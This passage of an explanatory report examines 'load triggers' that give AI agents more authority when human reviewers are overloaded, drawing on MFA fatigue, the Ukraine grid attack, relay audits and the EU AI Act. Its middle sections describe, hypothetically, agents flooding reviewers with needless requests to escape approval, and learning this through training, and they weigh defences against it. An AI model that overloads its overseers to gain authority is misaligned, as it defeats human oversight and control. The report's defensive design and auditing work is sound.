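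CISA recommends *number matching* as a stopgap. The login screen shows a number, and the user has to type it into the phone to approve the request. In an attack, only the attacker sees that screen, so an irritated user can't approve the request just by pressing a button, and sending more prompts gains the attacker little. CISA considers this weaker than phishing-resistant login methods, and an attacker could still talk a user into entering the number. CISA also advises companies to investigate refused prompts, since a refusal may mean that somebody has the password.

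Before an AI agent deletes a database, its human reviewer might have to type the database's name, which takes at least a moment's attention. Requiring this for every request would worsen the overload, so it suits only dangerous ones. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps*, researchers at Google DeepMind list approval fatigue among the traps that attackers could set for the person overseeing an agent. They call this category of traps largely unexplored.

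### The attack on Ukraine's grid

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies for several hours. They used stolen login details and the companies' own control software to open breakers, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the electricity industry's information-sharing centre. Operators' keyboards and mice were disabled, but they could watch on their screens what the attackers were doing, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert from ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial systems.

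During the attack, thousands of calls also flooded one company's customer call centre. This may have helped the attackers, because grid operators learn about an outage either from their control system or from customers who call, and the flood blocked those calls, as Robert Lee of SANS explained in eWeek's *Attacks on Ukrainian Power Providers Hold Lessons for the Future*. But according to the SANS and E-ISAC analysis, which Lee co-wrote, the attackers more likely wanted to frustrate customers than to hide the extent of the outage. ICS-CERT reports that the flood disrupted both customers' reports and the company's internal coordination.

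The attackers overloaded people and controlled their machines at the same time, so a trigger that responded to the flood by giving the control software more authority would have given that authority to the attackers. The case is still weak evidence about load triggers, because the flood didn't cause the outage and no machine gained authority as a result of it. ICS-CERT advises operators to plan for a control system that is actively working against them, and credits the Ukrainian companies' quick recovery to their experience of running the grid by hand. Where an attack is a plausible cause of overload, a designer should consider reducing the machine's authority.

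Security centres, where analysts review alerts about possible intrusions, are similarly exposed because an attacker can set off many harmless alerts to hide a serious one. If analysts can examine 200 alerts a day and choose at random from 1,000, they have a 20% chance of examining the one that matters. They would normally start with the most serious-looking alerts, but this helps only if the intrusion looks serious. A centre that automatically closed minor alerts on busy days would make the attacker's job easier, since the attacker could create the busy day. Turan's simulated attacker exploited the same limit on attention by hiding one malicious action among filler.

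### Organisations that get used to overload

An organisation can manufacture saturation without any bad intent, just by not replacing a reviewer who leaves. Take the earlier queue model with 46 requests an hour, and suppose the machine gains authority whenever ten or more requests are undecided. With one reviewer, the long-run share of time at or above ten is (46/48)¹⁰, or about 65%. With two reviewers it is less than 0.1%. Losing one person turns a rare exception into the normal mode. (The calculation ignores the requests that the machine would clear once it took over, which would break up the long spells of machine control into shorter ones.)

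Understaffing leads to late decisions and complaints, which put pressure on the organisation to hire. A trigger that gives the AI more authority when its overseers are saturated removes that pressure, because the AI clears the backlog and the complaints stop. The organisation saves a salary, while customers or other teams may be harmed by the AI's mistakes.

Needless prompts have a similar effect. *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications* (2022) examined the messages that online services send when someone logs in to an account. More than 95% of participants expected services to send them, but over 90% didn't want one for every login, and 15% explicitly described fatigue. The researchers argue that notifications sent when there is no real risk teach people that all notifications are unimportant. A company that makes its AI agents ask about everything as a precaution may be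 teaching its reviewers the same thing about the agents' requests. When the reviewers stop reading them, their carelessness becomes an argument for taking the decisions away from them.

One remedy is to limit how many hours a month the trigger can give the AI extra authority. If the limit is 5% of working hours, a team that works 160 hours a month has eight hours. After that, requests wait for a person. Someone who isn't responsible for the staffing budget should control the limit. A real emergency might come after the hours run out, so where waiting is dangerous, the trigger should keep working past the limit, but exceeding it should lead to an investigation.

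### Agents that gain by asking

Most coding agents have a reason to ask for approval less often, since every request delays the work. A load trigger can instead give them a reason to ask more often.

Suppose an agent finishes four tasks an hour when people must approve its actions and ten when they don't. A rule lets it act without approval once 30 requests are pending. The agent's work has produced 12 genuine requests. If it sends 18 needless ones, for example by splitting one question into several, the total reaches 30 and its output rises by six tasks an hour. Even if the agent spent 15 minutes producing the needless requests and finished nothing else in that time, it would lose only one task, which it would make up within ten minutes of gaining authority.

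Now suppose the trigger counts no more than ten pending requests from any one agent:

| What the agent sends | Counted without a cap | Tasks an hour without a cap | Counted with a cap of 10 | Tasks an hour with a cap of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 genuine requests | 12 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| 12 genuine and 18 needless | 30 | 10 | 10 | 4 |

With the cap, the needless requests still cost the agent 15 minutes of work and gain it nothing.

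Even with the cap, if two other agents already account for 20 requests, an agent with eight genuine ones can bring the total to 30 by adding two unnecessary ones. An agent that can start sub-agents could also have three of them send ten requests each, so the cap should cover all requests that originate from the same task or user. Reid and colleagues recommend ceilings on the number of sub-agents and how often they call other software. They propose this for sub-agents that keep running after their parent has stopped, but it would also limit this kind of flooding. An agent could still keep the queue full by making each request longer and slower to review, which a cap on the number of requests can't prevent.

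An agent could learn to overload its overseers without planning to. Many developers train agents by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that tends to precede a reward. If agents are rewarded for finishing tasks and gain authority during training when their overseers are saturated, runs that happen to contain more requests to overseers will finish more tasks, and training will reinforce sending those requests. An agent trained without this trigger might still work out the advantage from a description of the rule. Developers could remove this incentive by counting each task finished under extra authority as 0.4 of a task, though this would undervalue the agent's work in a real overload.

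The incentive to flood reviewers is a prediction from the rule and the agent's reward. There has been little opportunity to observe it, because no deployed agent appears to gain authority when its reviewers fall behind. The prediction is reason enough to check for the incentive before deploying such a rule, since a cap is easy to add and an agent that has learned to flood its reviewers may be hard to retrain.

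### Defences and their costs

The most direct defence is a trigger that its beneficiary can't influence. An agent can lengthen a queue but usually can't change how many reviewers are on duty, so a rule based on staffing would be hard for it to game. But that rule would miss days when a full team is overwhelmed, and the organisation could game it by scheduling fewer people. Since somebody can manipulate almost any measure of load, the designer has to work out who gains most from the handover and choose a measure they can't control.

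Per-source limits work well against a single agent or a faulty program. They work badly against an attacker with many identities, and hardly at all against a drone raid, where every drone is a separate track. They also keep reviewers from getting relief when one agent has a real burst of urgent work.

Slowing the source deals with that case better. If the agent must work more slowly once 30 requests are pending, flooding lowers its output and the incentive disappears. It makes sense to do this before raising anyone's authority, just as load shedding starts with a small stage. But slowing the source also delays legitimate work, which may be what an attacker wants. If a company locks an account after five refused login prompts, anyone who has the password can lock out its owner. A lockout is usually better than letting the attacker in, but it could be serious for a hospital or a power company.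 Slowing is also impossible when an adversary controls the source, as when a navy faces incoming missiles.

Giving the AI system extra authority over only reversible actions reduces what anyone can gain by causing overload. Of all these measures, this probably has the best balance of benefits and drawbacks for AI agents, because it limits the damage no matter who caused the overload, even if the trigger activated by mistake. It gives reviewers less relief, since the hardest requests stay with them, and a tired reviewer may still approve a bad one. Reversible actions can also take a long time to undo when there are many of them. If one wrong edit takes a minute to undo, 5,000 could take weeks.

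A second signal helps if the same person can't manipulate both. In the earlier example of two independent measures, each activated at 10% of the moments when the crew wasn't saturated. Suppose an attacker can force one of them to activate at any time:

| Rule | False activations without an attacker | False activations when an attacker controls one measure |
|---|---|---|
| Either measure is enough | 19% | 100% |
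| Both must agree | 1% | 10% |

Requiring two measures of overload to agree keeps most of its benefit, but it misses more real overloads. Queue length and review time are a poor pair because a flood of requests can both lengthen the queue and make reviewers hurry. Queue length and the number of separate people who have assigned work to the agents would be a better pair, because an agent can't easily increase that number.

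Hidden or varied thresholds make the trigger harder to aim for. They should also weaken the magnet effect, because traders, employees or agents can't rush towards a number they don't know. Suppose the threshold each day is a random whole number from 21 to 40. The agent that used to need 18 extra requests to activate the trigger would now succeed with that many on only half of days, and would need 28 to be sure. That is a real deterrent if every extra item is a $2,500 decoy, but it hardly matters to software that can send 28 requests as easily as 18. An agent or its user can also learn the day's threshold by noticing when approvals are no longer necessary.

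Keeping the threshold secret also prevents reviewers from seeing a handover coming. The air traffic controllers who reviewed CODA wanted several minutes' notice of a change of mode. An auditor who doesn't know which threshold applied at the time can't tell whether the trigger activated correctly. The organisation can hide the threshold from the agents and their users, but it should record each day's threshold in advance, somewhere that neither the agents nor the managers who benefit from a handover can alter it.

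## Auditing a trigger before and after it is used

Recording each day's threshold lets an auditor check that the trigger activated when the rule required it. Finding out whether the handover helped is harder, and the organisation has to start collecting evidence on that before the machine has any authority.

### Before use

The organisation starts by writing the rule down in full. Suppose a company wants an AI model to help the person who reviews its coding agents' requests. The rule might be that once at least 30 requests have been pending for ten minutes, the model may approve file changes that version control can undo, but not deletions, payments or messages to outsiders. The reviewer on duty may veto any approval. The model's authority ends when ten or fewer requests are pending and people can decide requests faster than new ones arrive, or after an hour, whichever comes first.

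The company should also write down in advance what result would make it withdraw the rule, such as a miss rate above 5%. If it decides later, people who have got used to the lighter workload will be tempted to pick a lenient standard.

Next, the company replays past data through the trigger. Suppose planted cases and review times point to 15 periods of saturation in six months of records. The trigger would have activated 14 times, nine of them during those periods, so it would have missed six periods and activated five times unnecessarily. A lower threshold would catch more periods but also cause more needless handovers. The company should choose the threshold using four months of the data and test it on the other two, since a threshold tuned to all six may fit chance patterns that won't recur. Even then, the test can't show whether the trigger will be gamed once it is in use, because the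 records come from a time when nobody had a reason to game it.

The company then has the model decide every request alongside its reviewers, without putting the model's decisions into effect, and compares those decisions with the decisions of rested people. Tired people are the wrong standard because if they approve 97% of requests, a model that approves everything will agree with them 97% of the time. Rested reviewers should decide a sample of the requests again, with ample time and without seeing either earlier answer, much as Reid and colleagues suggest for measuring what reviewers miss. The sample should include plenty of requests from the busiest hours. It should also include some on which the model and the original reviewer agreed, because both may have been wrong.

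A parallel run tests single decisions better than chains of them. If the model would have approved an edit that the reviewer refused, nobody learns what the agent would have done next.

### How many test cases are enough

Real harmful requests are usually too rare for the company to measure a miss rate, so it needs to plant test requests. It can give the same cases to people and to the machine, as Anthropic did in its study of 1,053 testers.

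If a machine misses a share p of harmful requests, its chance of catching n planted ones in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1%, that chance drops below 5% at n = 299, so an auditor who sees the machine catch 299 planted requests in a row can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 1%.

| Miss rate to rule out | Cases needed with no misses | Cases needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 |
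| 5% or more | 59 | 93 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

These are minimums, and a good machine can easily fail at them. A machine with a true miss rate of 0.5% has a 22% chance of handling 299 cases without a miss.

In live use, 299 planted cases can take years to collect. Suppose the trigger activates twice a month, the machine decides 60 requests each time, and one in 20 of those is planted. That gives six planted cases a month, so the test takes more than four years. The company will probably have replaced the model several times by then, and each replacement needs its own test.

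Testing offline is much faster, because a machine can decide thousands of recorded cases overnight, but the cases should resemble what arrives during an overload, such as bursts from a faulty agent, unfamiliar commands and deliberately disguised requests. Suppose the machine misses 0.2% of harmful requests on ordinary days and 10% during overload. It then has a 55% chance of passing a 299-case test drawn from ordinary days, even though it misses one in ten harmful requests when it has authority.

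They also have to differ from one another, since 300 versions of one trick come closer to one test than to 300. A standard approximation for cases that come in groups is

Effective number of cases = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the size of each group and r is the correlation between results within a group. If 300 cases consist of ten tricks with 30 versions each, and r is 0.2, they are worth about 44 independent cases. Passing all of them would show only that the miss rate is below roughly 7%.

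Offline tests leave out the people, who still have to notice the handover, use the veto and take the work back. A company can test these steps with drills that replay a recorded burst at full speed to whoever is on duty.

### A sample log entry

During use, the log should record the trigger's value all the time, including when the trigger is off. Otherwise an auditor can't find the overloads it missed. Each activation then needs an entry of its own. This invented one follows the rule above:

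| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Activation | 14:10, under version 3 of the rule |
| Trigger value | 34 requests pending; 30 or more since 14:00 |
| Source of the load | 94 requests in the past hour, 58 of them from one agent |
| Reviewers | One on duty; average review 60 seconds, against a usual 75 |
| Planted cases that day | One caught out of four |
| Other measures | Second reviewer called at 14:05, arrived at 14:40 |
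| Authority granted | Approve restorable file changes |
| Machine's decisions | 66 approved, 2 refused, 3 escalated (full list attached) |
| Vetoes | One, at 14:31; change undone by 14:35 |
| Return condition met | 14:46 |
| Hand-back | Reviewer accepted at 14:58 |
| Expiry | 15:10, not reached |

The trigger followed its rule, since the queue had stayed at 30 or more for ten minutes. But one agent sent 62% of the requests. The other agents sent 36 an hour, and a reviewer who takes 75 seconds per request can decide 48 an hour. Pausing that agent would have let the reviewer catch up without a handover, so the auditor should find out why it sent so many requests and recommend a cap.

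The times show two more problems. The machine took over only five minutes after the company called a second reviewer, who needed 35 minutes to arrive. The machine also kept its authority for 12 minutes after the return condition was met.

The log is less informative about the quality of the decisions. One catch out of four planted cases is consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from about 1% to 81%. The single veto doesn't show that the 65 approvals were right, because the reviewer may not have looked at them.

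Most systems don't keep records like this one. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that current logs typically cover inputs, outputs, software calls and errors, while many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to decide. It proposes that logs also record each transfer of authority, each point where a person exercised oversight, and who owned the final decision. The design is reasonable but still needs testing in use, since the paper illustrates it only with an invented hiring process and a real dispute over an airline's chatbot.

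All the clocks have to agree too, or a veto can seem to come before the action it stopped. A wrong time setting can also disrupt operations, which is worse than confusing an auditor. NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) describes a grid company that replaced a failed clock, configured the time signal incorrectly, and completely lost the ability to monitor and control its part of the grid.

### After each activation

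The auditor needs to establish whether people were saturated, whether the load was genuine, whether the machine did better than the alternatives, and whether authority returned to people on time. The log provides much of the evidence for the last of these. To check for saturation, rested reviewers can redo some of the decisions made just before the handover and count the mistakes the person on duty made. To check the load, someone can read a sample of the requests and count how many needed a decision.

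Comparing the machine's decisions with the alternatives is much harder, because nobody sees what people would have decided if it had not taken over. Rested reviewers can find the machine's mistakes afterwards, but their answers don't show what a tired colleague or a second reviewer would have decided at the time.

If a random tenth of the requests still went to the person on duty after the handover, comparing their results with the AI system's would overstate how well people would have done without the handover. Someone who has just lost nine tenths of the work is no longer saturated.

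Randomising whole activations avoids this. Each time the condition is met, a computer chooses at random whether the machine takes over or the company tries something else, such as pausing low-priority work. The varied daily threshold described earlier as a defence against gaming would have much the same effect. With 32 requests pending, the machine might take over on an afternoon when the threshold was 25 but not on one when it was 38. Because the thresholds were set at random, an auditor could compare many such afternoons fairly.

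A trigger that activates twice a month gives only 24 cases a year, or 12 for each of two arrangements, which is enough to detect only very large differences. Assigning the arrangements at random would also be indefensible on a warship under attack. Most organisations will have to compare them using drills and estimates of expected loss, and the auditor should label the result as an estimate.

Veyrié and colleagues argue that validation should cover people's workload and awareness, and how well person and machine divide their roles, as well as the quality of decisions. A machine could make every decision correctly during an activation and still leave its overseers unable to resume.

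### Signs of drift

A trigger that worked well when the company introduced it can get worse without any single activation looking wrong. Five measures help to reveal this. The figures are invented, for a team that works 160 hours a month:

| Measure | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 3 | 3 |
| Share of time at raised authority | 2% | 9% |
| Share of the machine's approvals that people vetoed | 4% | 1% |
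| Catch rate on planted cases, first hour of a session | 60% | 58% |
| Catch rate on planted cases, after three hours | 45% | 20% |

The trigger activated equally often in both months, but the average activation lasted almost five hours in the second month, up from about one hour in the first. The problem is probably the return condition or a habit of renewing authority, so raising the threshold would not fix it.

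On its own, a falling veto rate could mean that the machine has improved or that people have stopped checking it. Here the catch rate late in a session has also dropped, which makes inattention the likelier explanation. To rule out differences between people, the company should compare the same reviewers early and late in their sessions. It would need about 50 planted cases late in sessions in each period to reliably distinguish a catch rate of 45% from one of 20%.

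Monthly counts also vary by chance. If a trigger activates at random times, twice a month on average, the chance of five or more activations in a given month is about 5%, but the chance of at least one such month in a year is nearly half. One such month is a reason to read the log, and a second in a row is a reason to suspect that something has changed.

### How the grid reviews its relays

North American power companies must review how their relays behave, which makes the grid the best working model for this kind of audit. A relay *misoperation* occurs when a relay fails to trip when it should, trips too late, or trips needlessly. Under NERC's mandatory standard *PRC-004-6*, the review starts when a breaker opens in specified circumstances. The breaker's owner then has 120 days to determine whether the protection system misoperated. After identifying a cause, the owner of the faulty equipment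 has 60 days to write a plan to correct the cause or explain why it won't, according to *Protection System Standards* (Giffin, 2024).

ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) defines the misoperation rate as the number of misoperations divided by all protection system operations. WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025*, which covers the western grid, counts 53 misoperations in 1,223 operations in the last quarter of 2025, a rate of 4.3%. Six of the 53 were failures to trip or slow trips, so most of the others were presumably unnecessary trips.

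WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report Summary* (2025) gives a western rate of 4.55% for all of 2024, the lowest in five years. Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* reports that the rate in a large region of the central United States and Canada was nearly 6%, a six-year low. NERC describes the rate across North America as slowly decreasing but statistically stable.

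Even a mature technology with a precise trigger therefore operates incorrectly about one time in 20. The causes are often mundane. NERC attributes 43% of 2024 misoperations to human performance, and incorrect settings alone accounted for 26% of all misoperations that year.

NERC also found misoperations in 34 of the 60 significant transmission events of 2024. This doesn't prove that the misoperations made the events serious, because a large event involves many relays. If each relay operation had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, 56% of events with 16 operations would include at least one misoperation.

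An organisation with a load trigger could copy several parts of this system. Owners review relay operations by a deadline, even when nobody was harmed, and if they find a cause they must fix it or explain why they haven't. NERC also scores a misoperation as more serious when its cause is unknown, because that misoperation is more likely to happen again. A similar rule would discourage an organisation from closing an awkward review with "cause undetermined".

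The 120-day deadline for relay reviews would be too long for a load trigger. A trigger that activates twice a month could activate eight more times before the first review ends, so a deadline of a few days would be better. Reviewing only activations would also miss overloads in which the trigger stayed off. When a relay fails to trip, another usually clears the fault and a breaker opens anyway, which starts a review. Nothing similar happens when a load trigger fails to activate, so the auditor has to search the log for saturated periods when it was off. Engineers can also work out what a relay should have done from recordings of voltage and current, but nobody can reconstruct an overseer's state of mind so precisely.

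### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires logs and human oversight for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many used in hiring, credit and critical infrastructure. It exempts military systems, and an ordinary coding agent would not usually count as high-risk.

The European Commission's *Article 12* text requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, with logs that help people identify risks and monitor the systems in use. It sets minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. Those fields must include when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. They do not include workload or changes in the system's authority.

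The European Commission's *Article 14* text requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it in a safe state. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

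Neither duty applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, partly because technical standards were late. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* page, Article 12 now takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. The same postponement covers Article 14.

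Neither article mentions overload, whereas US Directive 3000.09 names saturation attacks. A regulator could still argue that an overseer with far more decisions than time can't "effectively" oversee anything. That seems a fair reading, but it doesn't define an acceptable load. The wording on automation bias does little to address that, because a reviewer can understand over-reliance and still have 46 requests an hour to decide. Requiring two people to confirm a match guards against one person's mistake but doubles the reviewing work, so without extra staff it could cause overload.

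*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between the companies that provide AI systems and the organisations that deploy them. This matters for overload because the provider designs the controls, but the deployer usually decides how many reviewers to employ and how much work to give them.

Enforcement will be difficult too. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing can't easily handle a requirement for effective oversight. An inspector can quickly confirm that a stop button exists, but needs planted cases or a drill to find out whether a reviewer would press it in time three hours into a busy shift. Neither article explicitly requires such tests.
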